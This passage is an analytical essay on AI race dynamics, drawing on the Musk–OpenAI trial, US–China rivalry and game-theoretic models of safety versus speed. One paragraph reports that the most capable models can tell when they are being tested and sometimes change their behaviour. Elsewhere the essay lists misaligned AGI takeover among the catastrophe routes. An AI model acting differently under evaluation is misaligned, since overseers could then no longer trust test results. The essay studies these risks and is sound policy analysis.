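Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, reported for NPR that Altman cited in court the founders' principle that no single person should control AGI. Keeping Musk out did not by itself secure that principle. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive, but when it did so, the dismissal lasted less than a week.

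### New companies, each founded as the safer one

OpenAI began as the safer alternative to Google. Within about two years, Musk had decided that it couldn't fill that role. By OpenAI's account, he left saying that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself.

Anthropic presents itself as a safety-focused company. Amodei and the other former OpenAI employees who founded it implied a judgment about OpenAI by leaving to do so, whether or not they called it reckless. People who trusted OpenAI to build AGI safely would have had little safety reason to leave and build it elsewhere.

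Musk founded xAI in 2023, this time with OpenAI as the rival that worried him. According to Fortune (2023), he complained that OpenAI, the nonprofit he had hoped would be a counterweight to Google, had turned into something else. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* notes that xAI was for-profit from the start.

In testimony reported in Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, Musk argued that the people building AGI must be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", and that OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought a profit. He then acknowledged that xAI also seeks a profit. Asked why he hadn't made xAI a charity, he said, "For-profit companies can be socially beneficial", according to Aaj News. Since both companies seek a profit, Musk needed some other reason to think OpenAI was less safe than xAI.

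Musk might have had a reason to think xAI safer, such as its safety practices or his own values. But SpaceX, which had bought xAI, was in the quiet period before its share offering, which let him avoid elaborating. He also showed little knowledge of OpenAI's practices. When OpenAI's lawyer Savitt asked about its "safety card", the document that reports a model's abilities and safety tests, Musk asked why it would be a card. Axios also points out that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had posted racist messages, made sexual images of adults without their consent and generated explicit images of children. These harms are far less severe than the catastrophes in the formula, but they make it harder to assume that xAI is more careful.

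During hours of questioning, Savitt implied that Musk's worries about safety grew stronger whenever someone else was in charge. Savitt was making this case as an opposing lawyer, and he could have said much the same of his own clients in 2015. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the field his lawyers described as a threat to human life. Someone who sincerely thinks every rival is worse would also build their own company, so Musk's decision needn't be hypocritical.

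### Why the developers cannot all be right

Suppose each of four developers puts its own chance of causing a catastrophe at 10% and everyone else's at 20%, but the true figure for all four is 15%. One of them calculates that racing would raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. It therefore expects racing to lower the total risk by 2 points, which is 20% of the 10-point difference it believes in. Because all four are in fact equally risky, its greater chance of winning would not lower the risk at all, yet it would accept up to 2 points of extra danger from haste.

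The other three make the same calculation, so each developer is acting responsibly by its own estimates when it speeds up. But if all four speed up equally, none becomes more likely to win, and the total risk goes from 15% to 15% plus d.

Developers may still differ in safety. Suppose three of the four have a true risk of 10% and the fourth has a risk of 40%. Each of the three careful developers then faces rivals with an average risk of 20%, just as it believed, and only the fourth is wrong about itself. Racing could help in this case, depending on whose chance of winning falls. If a careful developer takes 20 percentage points of that chance from the dangerous one, the total risk falls by 6 points before counting d. If it takes them from another careful developer, the total risk doesn't fall.

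A start-up may well weaken the company it recruits from more than the one it most fears. Musk hired Sutskever away from Google, the rival he was worried about. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Ruwitch reported that Altman told the jury Musk had tried to poach OpenAI's staff. A founder who leaves a fairly careful lab to start a slightly more careful one may judge both labs correctly and still do little about the worst developer in the field.

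The people making these estimates are also disproportionately those who rate their own lab's safety highly, because someone who thinks their lab would be no safer than Google has less reason to start it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of a related problem, the *unilateralist's curse*. When several actors can each take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious of them determines what happens to everyone. Those who most underestimate the risk they pose are likely to be among the first to take that step.

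Brockman expressed such optimism about OpenAI on 31 January 2018, when he wrote to Musk that "we uniquely are on trajectory to solving safety (at least in broad strokes)" within three years. Neither OpenAI nor anyone else had solved it by then, but anyone who believed the claim in 2018 would have put r_own far below r_rival.

### Democracies and China

When Musk raised the threat of Chinese theft in July 2017, Brockman replied that he agreed completely and proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company making AI and hardware in 2018, and finally turn into a "Government project (when: ??)". The last stage hasn't happened, but the argument is now about which country should win rather than which company.

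Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on countries like the United States developing AGI before authoritarian ones like China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake.

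The premise is most persuasive when it compares countries. Outsiders can check whether a country has competitive elections, independent courts and a free press without relying on anyone's opinion of Hassabis. The fear is also more specific. An authoritarian state with a decisive advantage might end free elections elsewhere and make its control over people permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant for most of their argument that it matters a great deal which state wins.

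Two claims about racing are easy to confuse. The first is that a country should race because losing would be bad for that country. This is as true for China as for the United States, so if it justifies one in racing, it justifies both. The second is that one country's victory would be better for the whole world, and only this claim makes r_rival larger than r_own. Altman and Amodei seem to mean the second, while the Action Plan's language about the United States and its allies is closer to the first.

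The second claim covers only part of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AGI could lead to catastrophe:

- A misaligned AGI takes over.
- Somebody uses an aligned AGI to dominate everyone else.
- A state that expects to lose starts a preventive war.
- Rapid change causes one disruption after another until society can't recover.
- People gradually hand over power to AI systems, each of which does what its user wants.

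The winner's form of government matters most to the second of these. A democracy might also handle some of the others better, for instance by allowing more public criticism of its AI projects. But racing would reduce this advantage because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, it encourages secrecy and leaves less time for legislation and debate.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared danger matters. Suppose a democracy that wins the race and keeps control of its AI has a 5% chance of misusing it catastrophically, while an authoritarian state in the same position has a 25% chance. Suppose also that either winner is equally likely to lose control of its AI, which is always catastrophic.

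| Chance that the winner loses control | Total risk if the democracy wins | Total risk if the authoritarian state wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| 30% | 33.5% | 47.5% | 14 points |
| 80% | 81% | 85% | 4 points |

The more likely a loss of control is, the less it matters who wins, even if the two governments stay the same. Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, made this point to Musk in the same email where he was so hopeful about solving safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He recommended a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan of people who preferred living under communism to nuclear war, and said OpenAI was not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Musk therefore had much of Achiam's objection in writing about three weeks before the staff meeting.

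Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that governments could reason the opposite way. If falling behind seems unacceptable, officials might tolerate a 10% or higher chance of losing control. Under the numbers above, accepting that risk would make sense only if racing changed the winner often enough to outweigh it.

Their own paper, published in October 2026, argues that a race would expose the United States to three dangers: losing the race, provoking a war with China, and humanity losing control of AI. Two of its three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so it extends their case more than it independently confirms it. But it adds two arguments that an American victory would be more dangerous than proponents of racing assume.

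An American monopoly on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could empower dictators in the United States. Aschenbrenner feared that such AI would let a regime coerce and manipulate its population forever. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable but see no reason why only China's rulers would be tempted. This is Brockman and Sutskever's objection to Musk applied to a whole country. Elections and courts are the main reason to expect restraint from a democracy, but a leader with that much power might be able to ignore them.

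Another question is what the winner would do with its lead. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to get well ahead, spend part of the lead on alignment, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China wouldn't attack first, that it would then submit or could be overthrown with acceptable losses, and that the US government would care about safety once it was ahead. They doubt the last assumption because the Trump administration, which has said it wants "global AI dominance", has in their view shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. The administration or the voters could change their minds, but r_own depends on whoever is in office when AGI arrives.

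Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing. They see less secrecy and looser controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. They note that even Washington has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were racing.

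This evidence bears more on whether China would win than on how it would use AGI. A government can be slow to pursue a technology and still abuse it. Rendall and colleagues also limit their claim to how China behaves in public, and a secret programme would look much the same from outside. So the critics have given good reason to think the difference between the two states is smaller than Altman, Amodei and Aschenbrenner suppose, but they haven't shown that it is zero. It could still be large if AGI can be controlled and American institutions can restrain whoever has it.

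The argument also can't justify American companies racing one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are all in the same democracy. If the only important difference is between the United States and China, it doesn't matter for the world's safety which of the three is ahead.

### What would show a real difference

Every developer says it cares about safety, so these statements don't show which one is safer. Better evidence would be a developer giving up something valuable while a rival was close behind, for example by delaying a profitable model after worrying test results. The closeness of the race matters because a developer with a long lead loses little by delaying, and one that is far behind may present a technical problem as caution.

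Enforceable limits on the people in charge would also count in a developer's favor. Musk's assurance that his control would be temporary offered little protection without a signed contract. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. Comparing two companies on this point means asking who could stop each chief executive from releasing a dangerous system, and whether that person could still do so if the staff and investors objected. The same questions apply to governments, with courts and legislatures in place of directors.

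Outsiders could also run the same tests on each developer's models and check how well each company protects its systems from theft. However, Rendall and colleagues point out that the most capable models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. Records of accidents might help, but only if all developers have to look for accidents and report them in the same way. Otherwise, a company that investigates its failures and publishes the results will look more dangerous than one that never checks.

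People who have worked for more than one developer are another source, because they have seen how each behaves. Rosie Campbell, formerly of OpenAI, has compared OpenAI with xAI, but she knows only OpenAI from the inside. Surveys could gather more outside opinions like hers by asking each company's staff which *other* developer they would trust most with AGI. Herodotus describes a vote among the Greek commanders on who had served best against the Persians. Each put himself first, but most put Themistocles second, so the second votes were the useful ones for comparing the commanders.

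Even a reliable ranking wouldn't be enough to justify a race. In the earlier example, where racing raised a developer's chance of winning by 20 points and added 3 points of danger, it broke even only if the rival was 15 points more likely to cause a catastrophe. If the safer developer had a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival 15%, racing would remove 0.6 points of risk (20% of the 3-point difference) and add 3.

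## Whether going faster changes who gets there first

The examples so far have assumed that racing raises a developer's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. This increase is q1 − q0 in the race condition, and a developer has to guess its size. Musk wrote down several of his guesses in 2018, and enough time has passed to check them.

### Musk's forecast and what happened

In 2016, Musk told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, in an email that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. He wondered whether making OpenAI a nonprofit had been a mistake, because its sense of urgency was "not as high". Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered his cross-examination for The Verge, report that he dismissed the email as speculation.

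On 31 January 2018, Elon Musk told OpenAI's other founders that it was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". In its later timeline of the dispute, OpenAI summarised this as certain failure unless it merged into Tesla. But in the email, which OpenAI published below the timeline, Musk named two ways to avoid failure, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, "Perhaps both simultaneously". The next day he added that OpenAI must hire many key people from Google and DeepMind or "assume failure", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk said Gabe Newell gets 'two thumbs up from me'*.

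Within days Musk had settled on Tesla. He forwarded an email proposing that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and called this the only path with any hope against Google, though he wrote that even then the chance of being a counterweight was small: "It just isn't zero". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange without naming who wrote the forwarded email. Lopatto and Robertson describe a trial exhibit in which Andrej Karpathy, a researcher Musk had hired away from OpenAI to Tesla, made the same proposal, so Karpathy probably wrote the email.

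These estimates make a poor case for racing. Suppose Tesla had a 5% chance of beating Google if Musk tried and none if he didn't. Even if Google's victory meant certain catastrophe and Tesla's meant perfect safety, racing would reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 5 percentage points. If Google's victory were 40 points riskier than Tesla's, as the rival's was in the earlier example, racing would remove 2 points of risk, less than the 3 that haste added there.

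Musk may have wanted to restrain Google rather than beat it. In an email reproduced by The Verge (2026), he told Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve, that Tesla could spend billions of dollars a year on hardware and so had a "dark horse chance to keep Google honest". A strong competitor might restrain Google without overtaking it, which would lower r_rival in the formula and leave q1 unchanged. But it could equally make Google hurry.

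OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and GPT-4 outperformed every other model then open to the public. OpenAI, which Musk had written off in December 2018, was therefore ahead of Tesla and the rest of the field a little over four years later. Musk testified in April 2026 that Tesla was not making AGI and that xAI would probably not be the first to get there. He had some reason to play down both companies' prospects, because OpenAI was portraying his lawsuit as an attack by a competitor. OpenAI's lawyer confronted him with a post from the same year predicting that Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI.

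Musk's December 2018 estimate of 0% applied "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", so later events don't simply refute it. OpenAI then changed a great deal, setting up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and taking Microsoft's money. Musk misjudged who could raise the money needed to compete with Google, but he was right about how much it would take. Altman had come to agree with him on the amount by October 2020, when he wrote that there was no way to "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", in a message listed by Internal Tech Emails.

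OpenAI's rise is decent evidence that effort can change who leads. But most of that effort consisted of money, chips and a research bet that paid off. A company can also gain time by cutting its safety tests short, which probably adds much more danger for each week saved. OpenAI's rise doesn't show that cutting tests short would have changed who led.

It also shows how badly an insider can misjudge the odds. Musk knew OpenAI's finances and research plans, and was sure enough to write "Not 1%". A developer that wrongly thinks it will lose at its present pace sets q0 too low, and so overestimates what it would gain by racing.

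### When the rival responds

Competitors usually respond when someone passes them. Google announced its own chatbot about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and in April 2023 it merged Google Brain with DeepMind. A developer that estimates q1 by assuming its rivals won't respond is therefore probably too optimistic.

In the earlier example with the more dangerous rival, racing raised the developer's chance of winning from 20% to 40% and lowered the total risk from 42% to 37%, provided the rival didn't react. If the rival speeds up too, it cancels some of that 20-point gain. In the last column, d rises steadily from 3 points to 5 as the rival's response grows, to account for the extra danger when both sides hurry.

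| Share of the gain the rival cancels | Developer's chance of winning | Total risk, d fixed at 3 points | Total risk, d rising to 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 37% | 37% |
| Half | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| Three quarters | 25% | 43% | 44.5% |
| All | 20% | 45% | 47% |

If d stays at 3, racing helps until the rival cancels 62.5% of the gain, but if d rises, that threshold falls to 50%. If the rival matches the developer completely, the odds return to 20% and the only lasting effect of racing is the added danger.

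If the rival fully matches the speedup, both developers also face the same choice again at a higher speed. If each round adds 3 percentage points of risk, three rounds raise the total from 42% to 51%, while the developer's chance of winning stays at 20%.

Some rivals can't speed up in response because they already spend all the money they can raise or can't buy more chips. Others may not know they are behind. Racing is worth more against such rivals, but hiding progress from them takes secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's safety work.

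A big lead does not always persuade rivals to give up. Musk planned a second effort at Tesla when DeepMind was ahead and founded xAI when OpenAI was. Each new entrant adds a competitor that might respond when a developer speeds up.

Holding back doesn't reliably prevent a race either. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude, its AI model, by roughly six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race". This was just before the release of ChatGPT, which started one anyway. Amodei thinks the delay had real commercial consequences. Yet Anthropic was at or near the front by late 2026, so a six-month delay in 2022 did not determine who would lead four years later. This is a single case, and a delay of that length might matter much more close to AGI.

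### Whether OpenAI made the race worse

Critics say Musk and Altman created the race they feared by founding OpenAI to balance Google. Musk's testimony gives this view some support. He told the jury that in 2015 "There was no counterbalance" to Google, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. A company that far ahead has little reason to hurry, but OpenAI gave Google one, and Anthropic later added another well-funded developer.

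*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* considers the same problem for Anthropic and concludes that the company probably does bring AGI closer, "at least a little", because its presence pressures OpenAI to release models with less care. Even a company indifferent to human extinction would normally wait to fix bugs and security holes, but it is more willing to skip those fixes when a competitor might release first. If a third or fourth competitor adds some pressure, the first serious one presumably added more.

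But Google had some competition before OpenAI. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Facebook's AI lab had 15,000 to 20,000 graphics processors, when OpenAI had 600. Google Brain and DeepMind, Google's two groups, competed for hardware, and he had heard that Brain's experiments used up DeepMind's quotas. That same month China announced plans to match American AI research facilities by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. Chips were also improving quickly, so somebody would probably have tried training very large models within a few years.

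OpenAI probably made the race more intense, but nobody can say by how much. That depends on when Google would have released a chatbot if ChatGPT hadn't existed, and on what Sutskever, Amodei and Musk would have done with their time and money instead. Google's internal plans from 2021 and 2022 could narrow down the chatbot's release date. They couldn't show how much sooner AGI will arrive because of OpenAI, since AGI has not arrived and there is no history without OpenAI to compare with this one. Even a reliable estimate of that wouldn't settle whether founding OpenAI made the world more dangerous, because OpenAI also paid for safety research, some of which might not have happened elsewhere.

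OpenAI did change who led the race, as its founders intended, but Musk did not get the result he wanted. By 2023 he thought OpenAI itself needed a counterweight. Taking the lead from a distrusted rival helps only if it goes to someone safer, and Musk, who left OpenAI after two years, had little say in that.

### How far apart the developers are

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He was explaining why a six-week delay was a serious sacrifice, and a short lead makes the delay look more serious. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he was also supporting tighter limits on chip sales to China, which are easier to justify if China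 is close behind.

Test scores from the same month support him on the American companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, compared the newest models on 19 November. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many tests into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 61. On another combined measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, Astra matched Fable. The three companies were so close that the order at the top depended on which tests were used.

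Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were much further behind. Mowshowitz called the gap on the Artificial Analysis index very large and noted that no open model of Fable's class had appeared. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so this fits the longer lead that Amodei claimed over China. But Anthropic has also argued, in its scenarios for 2028, that Chinese labs are "not far behind" in model intelligence, despite a substantial American lead in computing power. Neither index measures the gap in months, and people can disagree about whether the same gap is large or small.

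Public scores also leave out models that companies haven't released. Anthropic had trained a model at the level of Mythos, its most capable line, by February 2026 but didn't make it generally available until June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). A rival that compared only generally available models that spring would have underestimated Anthropic's progress by up to four months, which is as large as the leads Amodei describes.

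When developers are only weeks apart, a small increase in speed can change who finishes first, so racing may greatly raise a developer's chance of winning (q1 − q0). But a lead that short usually leaves the risk if that developer wins (r_own) barely lower than the risk if a rival wins (r_rival), so changing the winner achieves little. If one developer is two years ahead, who finishes first matters more, but an ordinary increase in speed is unlikely to change the winner.

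Racing in a close contest therefore makes the most sense for a developer that expects a small lead to grow suddenly, perhaps because the first AGI would speed up its own research. Without such a jump, the developer takes on extra danger to be first by a few weeks.

### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that reaches a dangerous level of capability before anyone else can stop there and use its lead to work on alignment, testing and security. On this view, getting there first is valuable because it gives a careful developer time that a developer in second place would not have.

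Today's leads leave little time for pauses. If a lab is three months, or about 13 weeks, ahead of OpenAI, a six-week pause like Anthropic's uses nearly half of that lead, and a second would use almost all the rest. Against a Chinese developer 6 to 12 months behind, six weeks is 12% to 23% of the lead, so the same pause may be acceptable against China but a serious setback against OpenAI.

Anthropic says it has already used a lead in this way. It had trained a Mythos-level model by February but at first gave it only to a small number of partners, who used it to strengthen defences against cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports the four-month wait as part of Amodei's defence of the company's record. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

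Much of that cost was probably commercial. Anthropic withheld the model from most customers, but it still had the model and could keep developing the next one. Delaying a training run gives up more of a company's technical lead, though the company can still continue other work. Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his November essay that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

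To plan a pause, a developer has to know how far ahead it is. If it believes it is three months ahead but is really only one month ahead, a six-week pause would let its rival overtake it. According to Zvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI published how the *perplexity* of its models had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same, which would make comparison easier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Companies would need to test their models on the same text for the figures to be comparable, and somebody would have to check that they hadn't left out their best model.

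A developer that pauses must also keep its lead during the pause. Musk admitted in court that xAI "partly" *distils* OpenAI's models, which means training its own on their outputs, although The Decoder notes that the extent is unclear. Amodei doesn't consider distillation a serious commercial threat to Anthropic. He worries more that a copy could acquire a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), a Russian news report. That would be about the worst outcome for a developer that had paused to build those safeguards, since its rival would gain the abilities in the meantime.

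Keeping a model from the public makes it much harder to distil, but doesn't stop anyone from stealing its weights, the numbers that make it work. A thief who got them would erase the developer's lead in a day. For this reason, Anthropic has started training sensitive models on isolated computers, and it says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It is therefore using some of the time it gained by pausing to protect the lead that allowed it to pause.

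Racing to gain a lead also adds danger. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies "but being ahead also accelerates the field". If a developer adds 3 points of danger by racing to a three-month lead, its pause has to remove more than 3 points to reduce danger overall, unless racing also made a more dangerous rival less likely to win.

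Finally, the leader has to be willing to stop, and it may not be if it thinks its rivals are much more dangerous. The developer in the earlier example has a 40% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while its rival's victory carries a 50% chance. If a pause cut the developer's own risk from 10% to 7% but also cut its chance of winning from 40% to 35%, the total risk, leaving out d, would rise from 34% to almost 35%, because the rival's greater chance of winning would outweigh the developer's added safety. If the rival's victory carried only a 20% chance of catastrophe, the same pause would lower the total from 16% to about 15.5%.

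A developer that races because it thinks its rival is terrible always has a reason not to pause, unless its lead is so long that pausing would barely change its chance of winning. A lead of a few months is probably too short for that.

Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". The critic Nathan Calvin thinks its behaviour looks like exactly that, and has pointed to its enormous orders for computing power and its use of Claude to do research on future models. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it believed AI couldn't be built safely and, in the same sentence, that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first. If Anthropic got an alarming test result while a Chinese lab was three months behind, it might not be able to honour both commitments.

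## What models of AI races show about safety

The race condition treats d, the danger that haste adds, as a given number. But developers choose how much danger to add, and each one's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Several researchers have built mathematical models of these choices. The models can show whether a sensible developer would cut its safety work in a given situation, and the results are sometimes unexpected. They can't show how dangerous AGI will be, because the modellers have to assume a level of danger.

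### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the first AI counts, so the risk of disaster depends on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

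A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's lead Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can settle for second place. The leader's AI then works with probability s, which is worth 1 − e to the follower, so the follower expects (1 − e)s. Or the follower can overtake. To get the higher score, it has to cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ. Since it then wins, that is also its chance of success and its expected payoff. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

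s − Δ > (1 − e)s,

which is the same as s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking this, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. For a lead of 0.2, this gives:

| Enmity e | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff, whether it settles or overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

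The same lead is enough for complete safety against a mildly hostile rival, but leaves an 80% chance of disaster against a bitter one. Δ/e, the lead divided by the level of hostility, is the best case for safety because a follower that still has precautions could cut them and force the leader to do the same. The follower would still lose, and a disaster would be more likely.

In 2018 DeepMind had a long lead, so by this reasoning it could be quite cautious and still stay ahead, however much Musk dreaded its victory. As OpenAI caught up, the same dread became more dangerous. With e at 1, a leader whose lead shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2 has to cut its safety level from 0.6 to 0.2. This supports the critics who say OpenAI's founders worsened the race they feared, provided AI companies really do gain speed by dropping precautions.

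### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that, which they thought was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, ability decides the race and a team gains little by dropping precautions. When µ is small, a reckless team can beat an able one. With µ at 2 and e at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

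| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually shortens the lead. When every team's capability is public, the best of two teams leads by 0.67 on average, and the best of five by only 0.33.

Less intuitively, information can encourage recklessness, because a team that knows where it stands can tell when taking risks would help it win, which is when it is weak or a rival is close. Without that knowledge, a team has to choose one safety level for every situation, including those in which it would have won easily.

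Both findings have exceptions. If enmity is low and capability matters little, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own. If capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the risk. With µ at 6 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut their precautions in this case and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

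To make AI safer, Armstrong and colleagues mostly recommend merging teams so that fewer compete, and building trust between those that remain.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that having more competitors can be dangerous, but for a different reason. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to bring doom when it arrives. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it more or less dangerous depending on the size of the market. When the market is beyond a critical size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

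### Why a bigger disaster may not slow anyone down

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first circulated December 2025) shows how it could make sense for each competitor to race towards something with a negative expected value, even though doing so seems irrational.

Suppose two developers could each deploy AGI now. The first to do so wins a prize worth 100 and pays 10 in costs, and the other gets nothing. The AGI is aligned with probability 80%. If it isn't, the disaster costs each of them 1,000, no matter who deployed it. A developer that deploys expects

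0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130.

If it waits and the other deploys, it expects

−0.2 × 1,000 = −200.

Deploying is terrible, but waiting is worse by 70. If the loss from the disaster is 2,000 instead, the payoffs become −330 and −400, and the difference is still 70 because both include the same expected loss. However bad the disaster, a developer therefore deploys for any prize above 12.5, the point at which 80% of the prize covers the cost of 10.

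Without a rival, the developer would deploy only for a prize above 262.5, which would also cover its expected loss from the disaster. Tan calls the range between this value and the lower threshold that applies with a rival the *suicide region*. Doubling the loss from the disaster raises the upper end to 512.5 but doesn't change the lower end, so a worse disaster widens the range of prizes for which deployment is a mistake without deterring deployment.

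Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. In the AGI race, a rival's AGI could destroy a developer that holds back.

The comparison leaves out the possibility that both developers wait, in which case each would get 0, far better than −130. Tan omits it on the grounds that once a race is under way, a developer has to take its rival's acceleration as given. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose 2025 model Tan discusses, let both sides choose before the race begins, and in their model a large enough disaster makes mutual restraint stable. Tan also accepts that if reliable monitoring showed that the rival was far from deploying, a developer would again factor the disaster into its decision and might wait and do more safety research. But Tan expects this period to end in a sprint when the developer that is behind sees its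 rival about to finish.

The expected loss from disaster also cancels out only if the two developers are equally safe. Suppose the first developer still puts its own chance of success at 80% but gives its rival only 70%. Its expected loss from waiting is now 300, so deploying beats waiting by 170 instead of 70. Tan calls the extra 100 the "saviour premium". If the loss from a disaster is 2,000, the premium doubles, so a developer that fears catastrophe more has more reason to hurry. But if it thinks its rival has a 90% chance of success, its expected loss from waiting is only 100, and it should let the rival go first.

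The saviour premium is a mathematical version of Musk's argument about DeepMind. If two developers each believe they are the safer one, both will add the premium to their calculations.

Tan suggests two remedies. One is to make whoever deploys an uncertified AGI forfeit a deposit, which would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to remove the problem entirely. No company could post a deposit that large for a global catastrophe, though Tan argues that a smaller one would still help. The other is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example, that share would have to be 49% for the developers to wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. A 30% share would only raise the prize at which they deploy from 12.5 to about 31.

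### When danger does stop the race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, enough danger can make two selfish firms slow down without any agreement or government intervention.

In a model with two firms, each chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, more slowly than capability can. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm wants to be ahead because its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The alternative to racing is *pacing*, in which both firms advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

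Suppose that a year of its own work at full speed raises a firm's profits by 82%, that a year of its rival's work at full speed cuts them by a third, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 22% a year. If both pace, they grow by about 11%. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh's conditions then give three outcomes:

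| Chance of disaster per year above the threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Permanent pacing can't last, because either firm gains by racing |
| About 10% to 26% | Both firms may race or both may pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above about 26% | Pacing can last, and racing at all times cannot |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about alone. In one case Fudenberg and Koh analyze, a leader that slows down while its rival never does ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. Above the upper limit, the leader does better by slowing down for a while, even against such a rival, because the danger it avoids outweighs the ground it loses.

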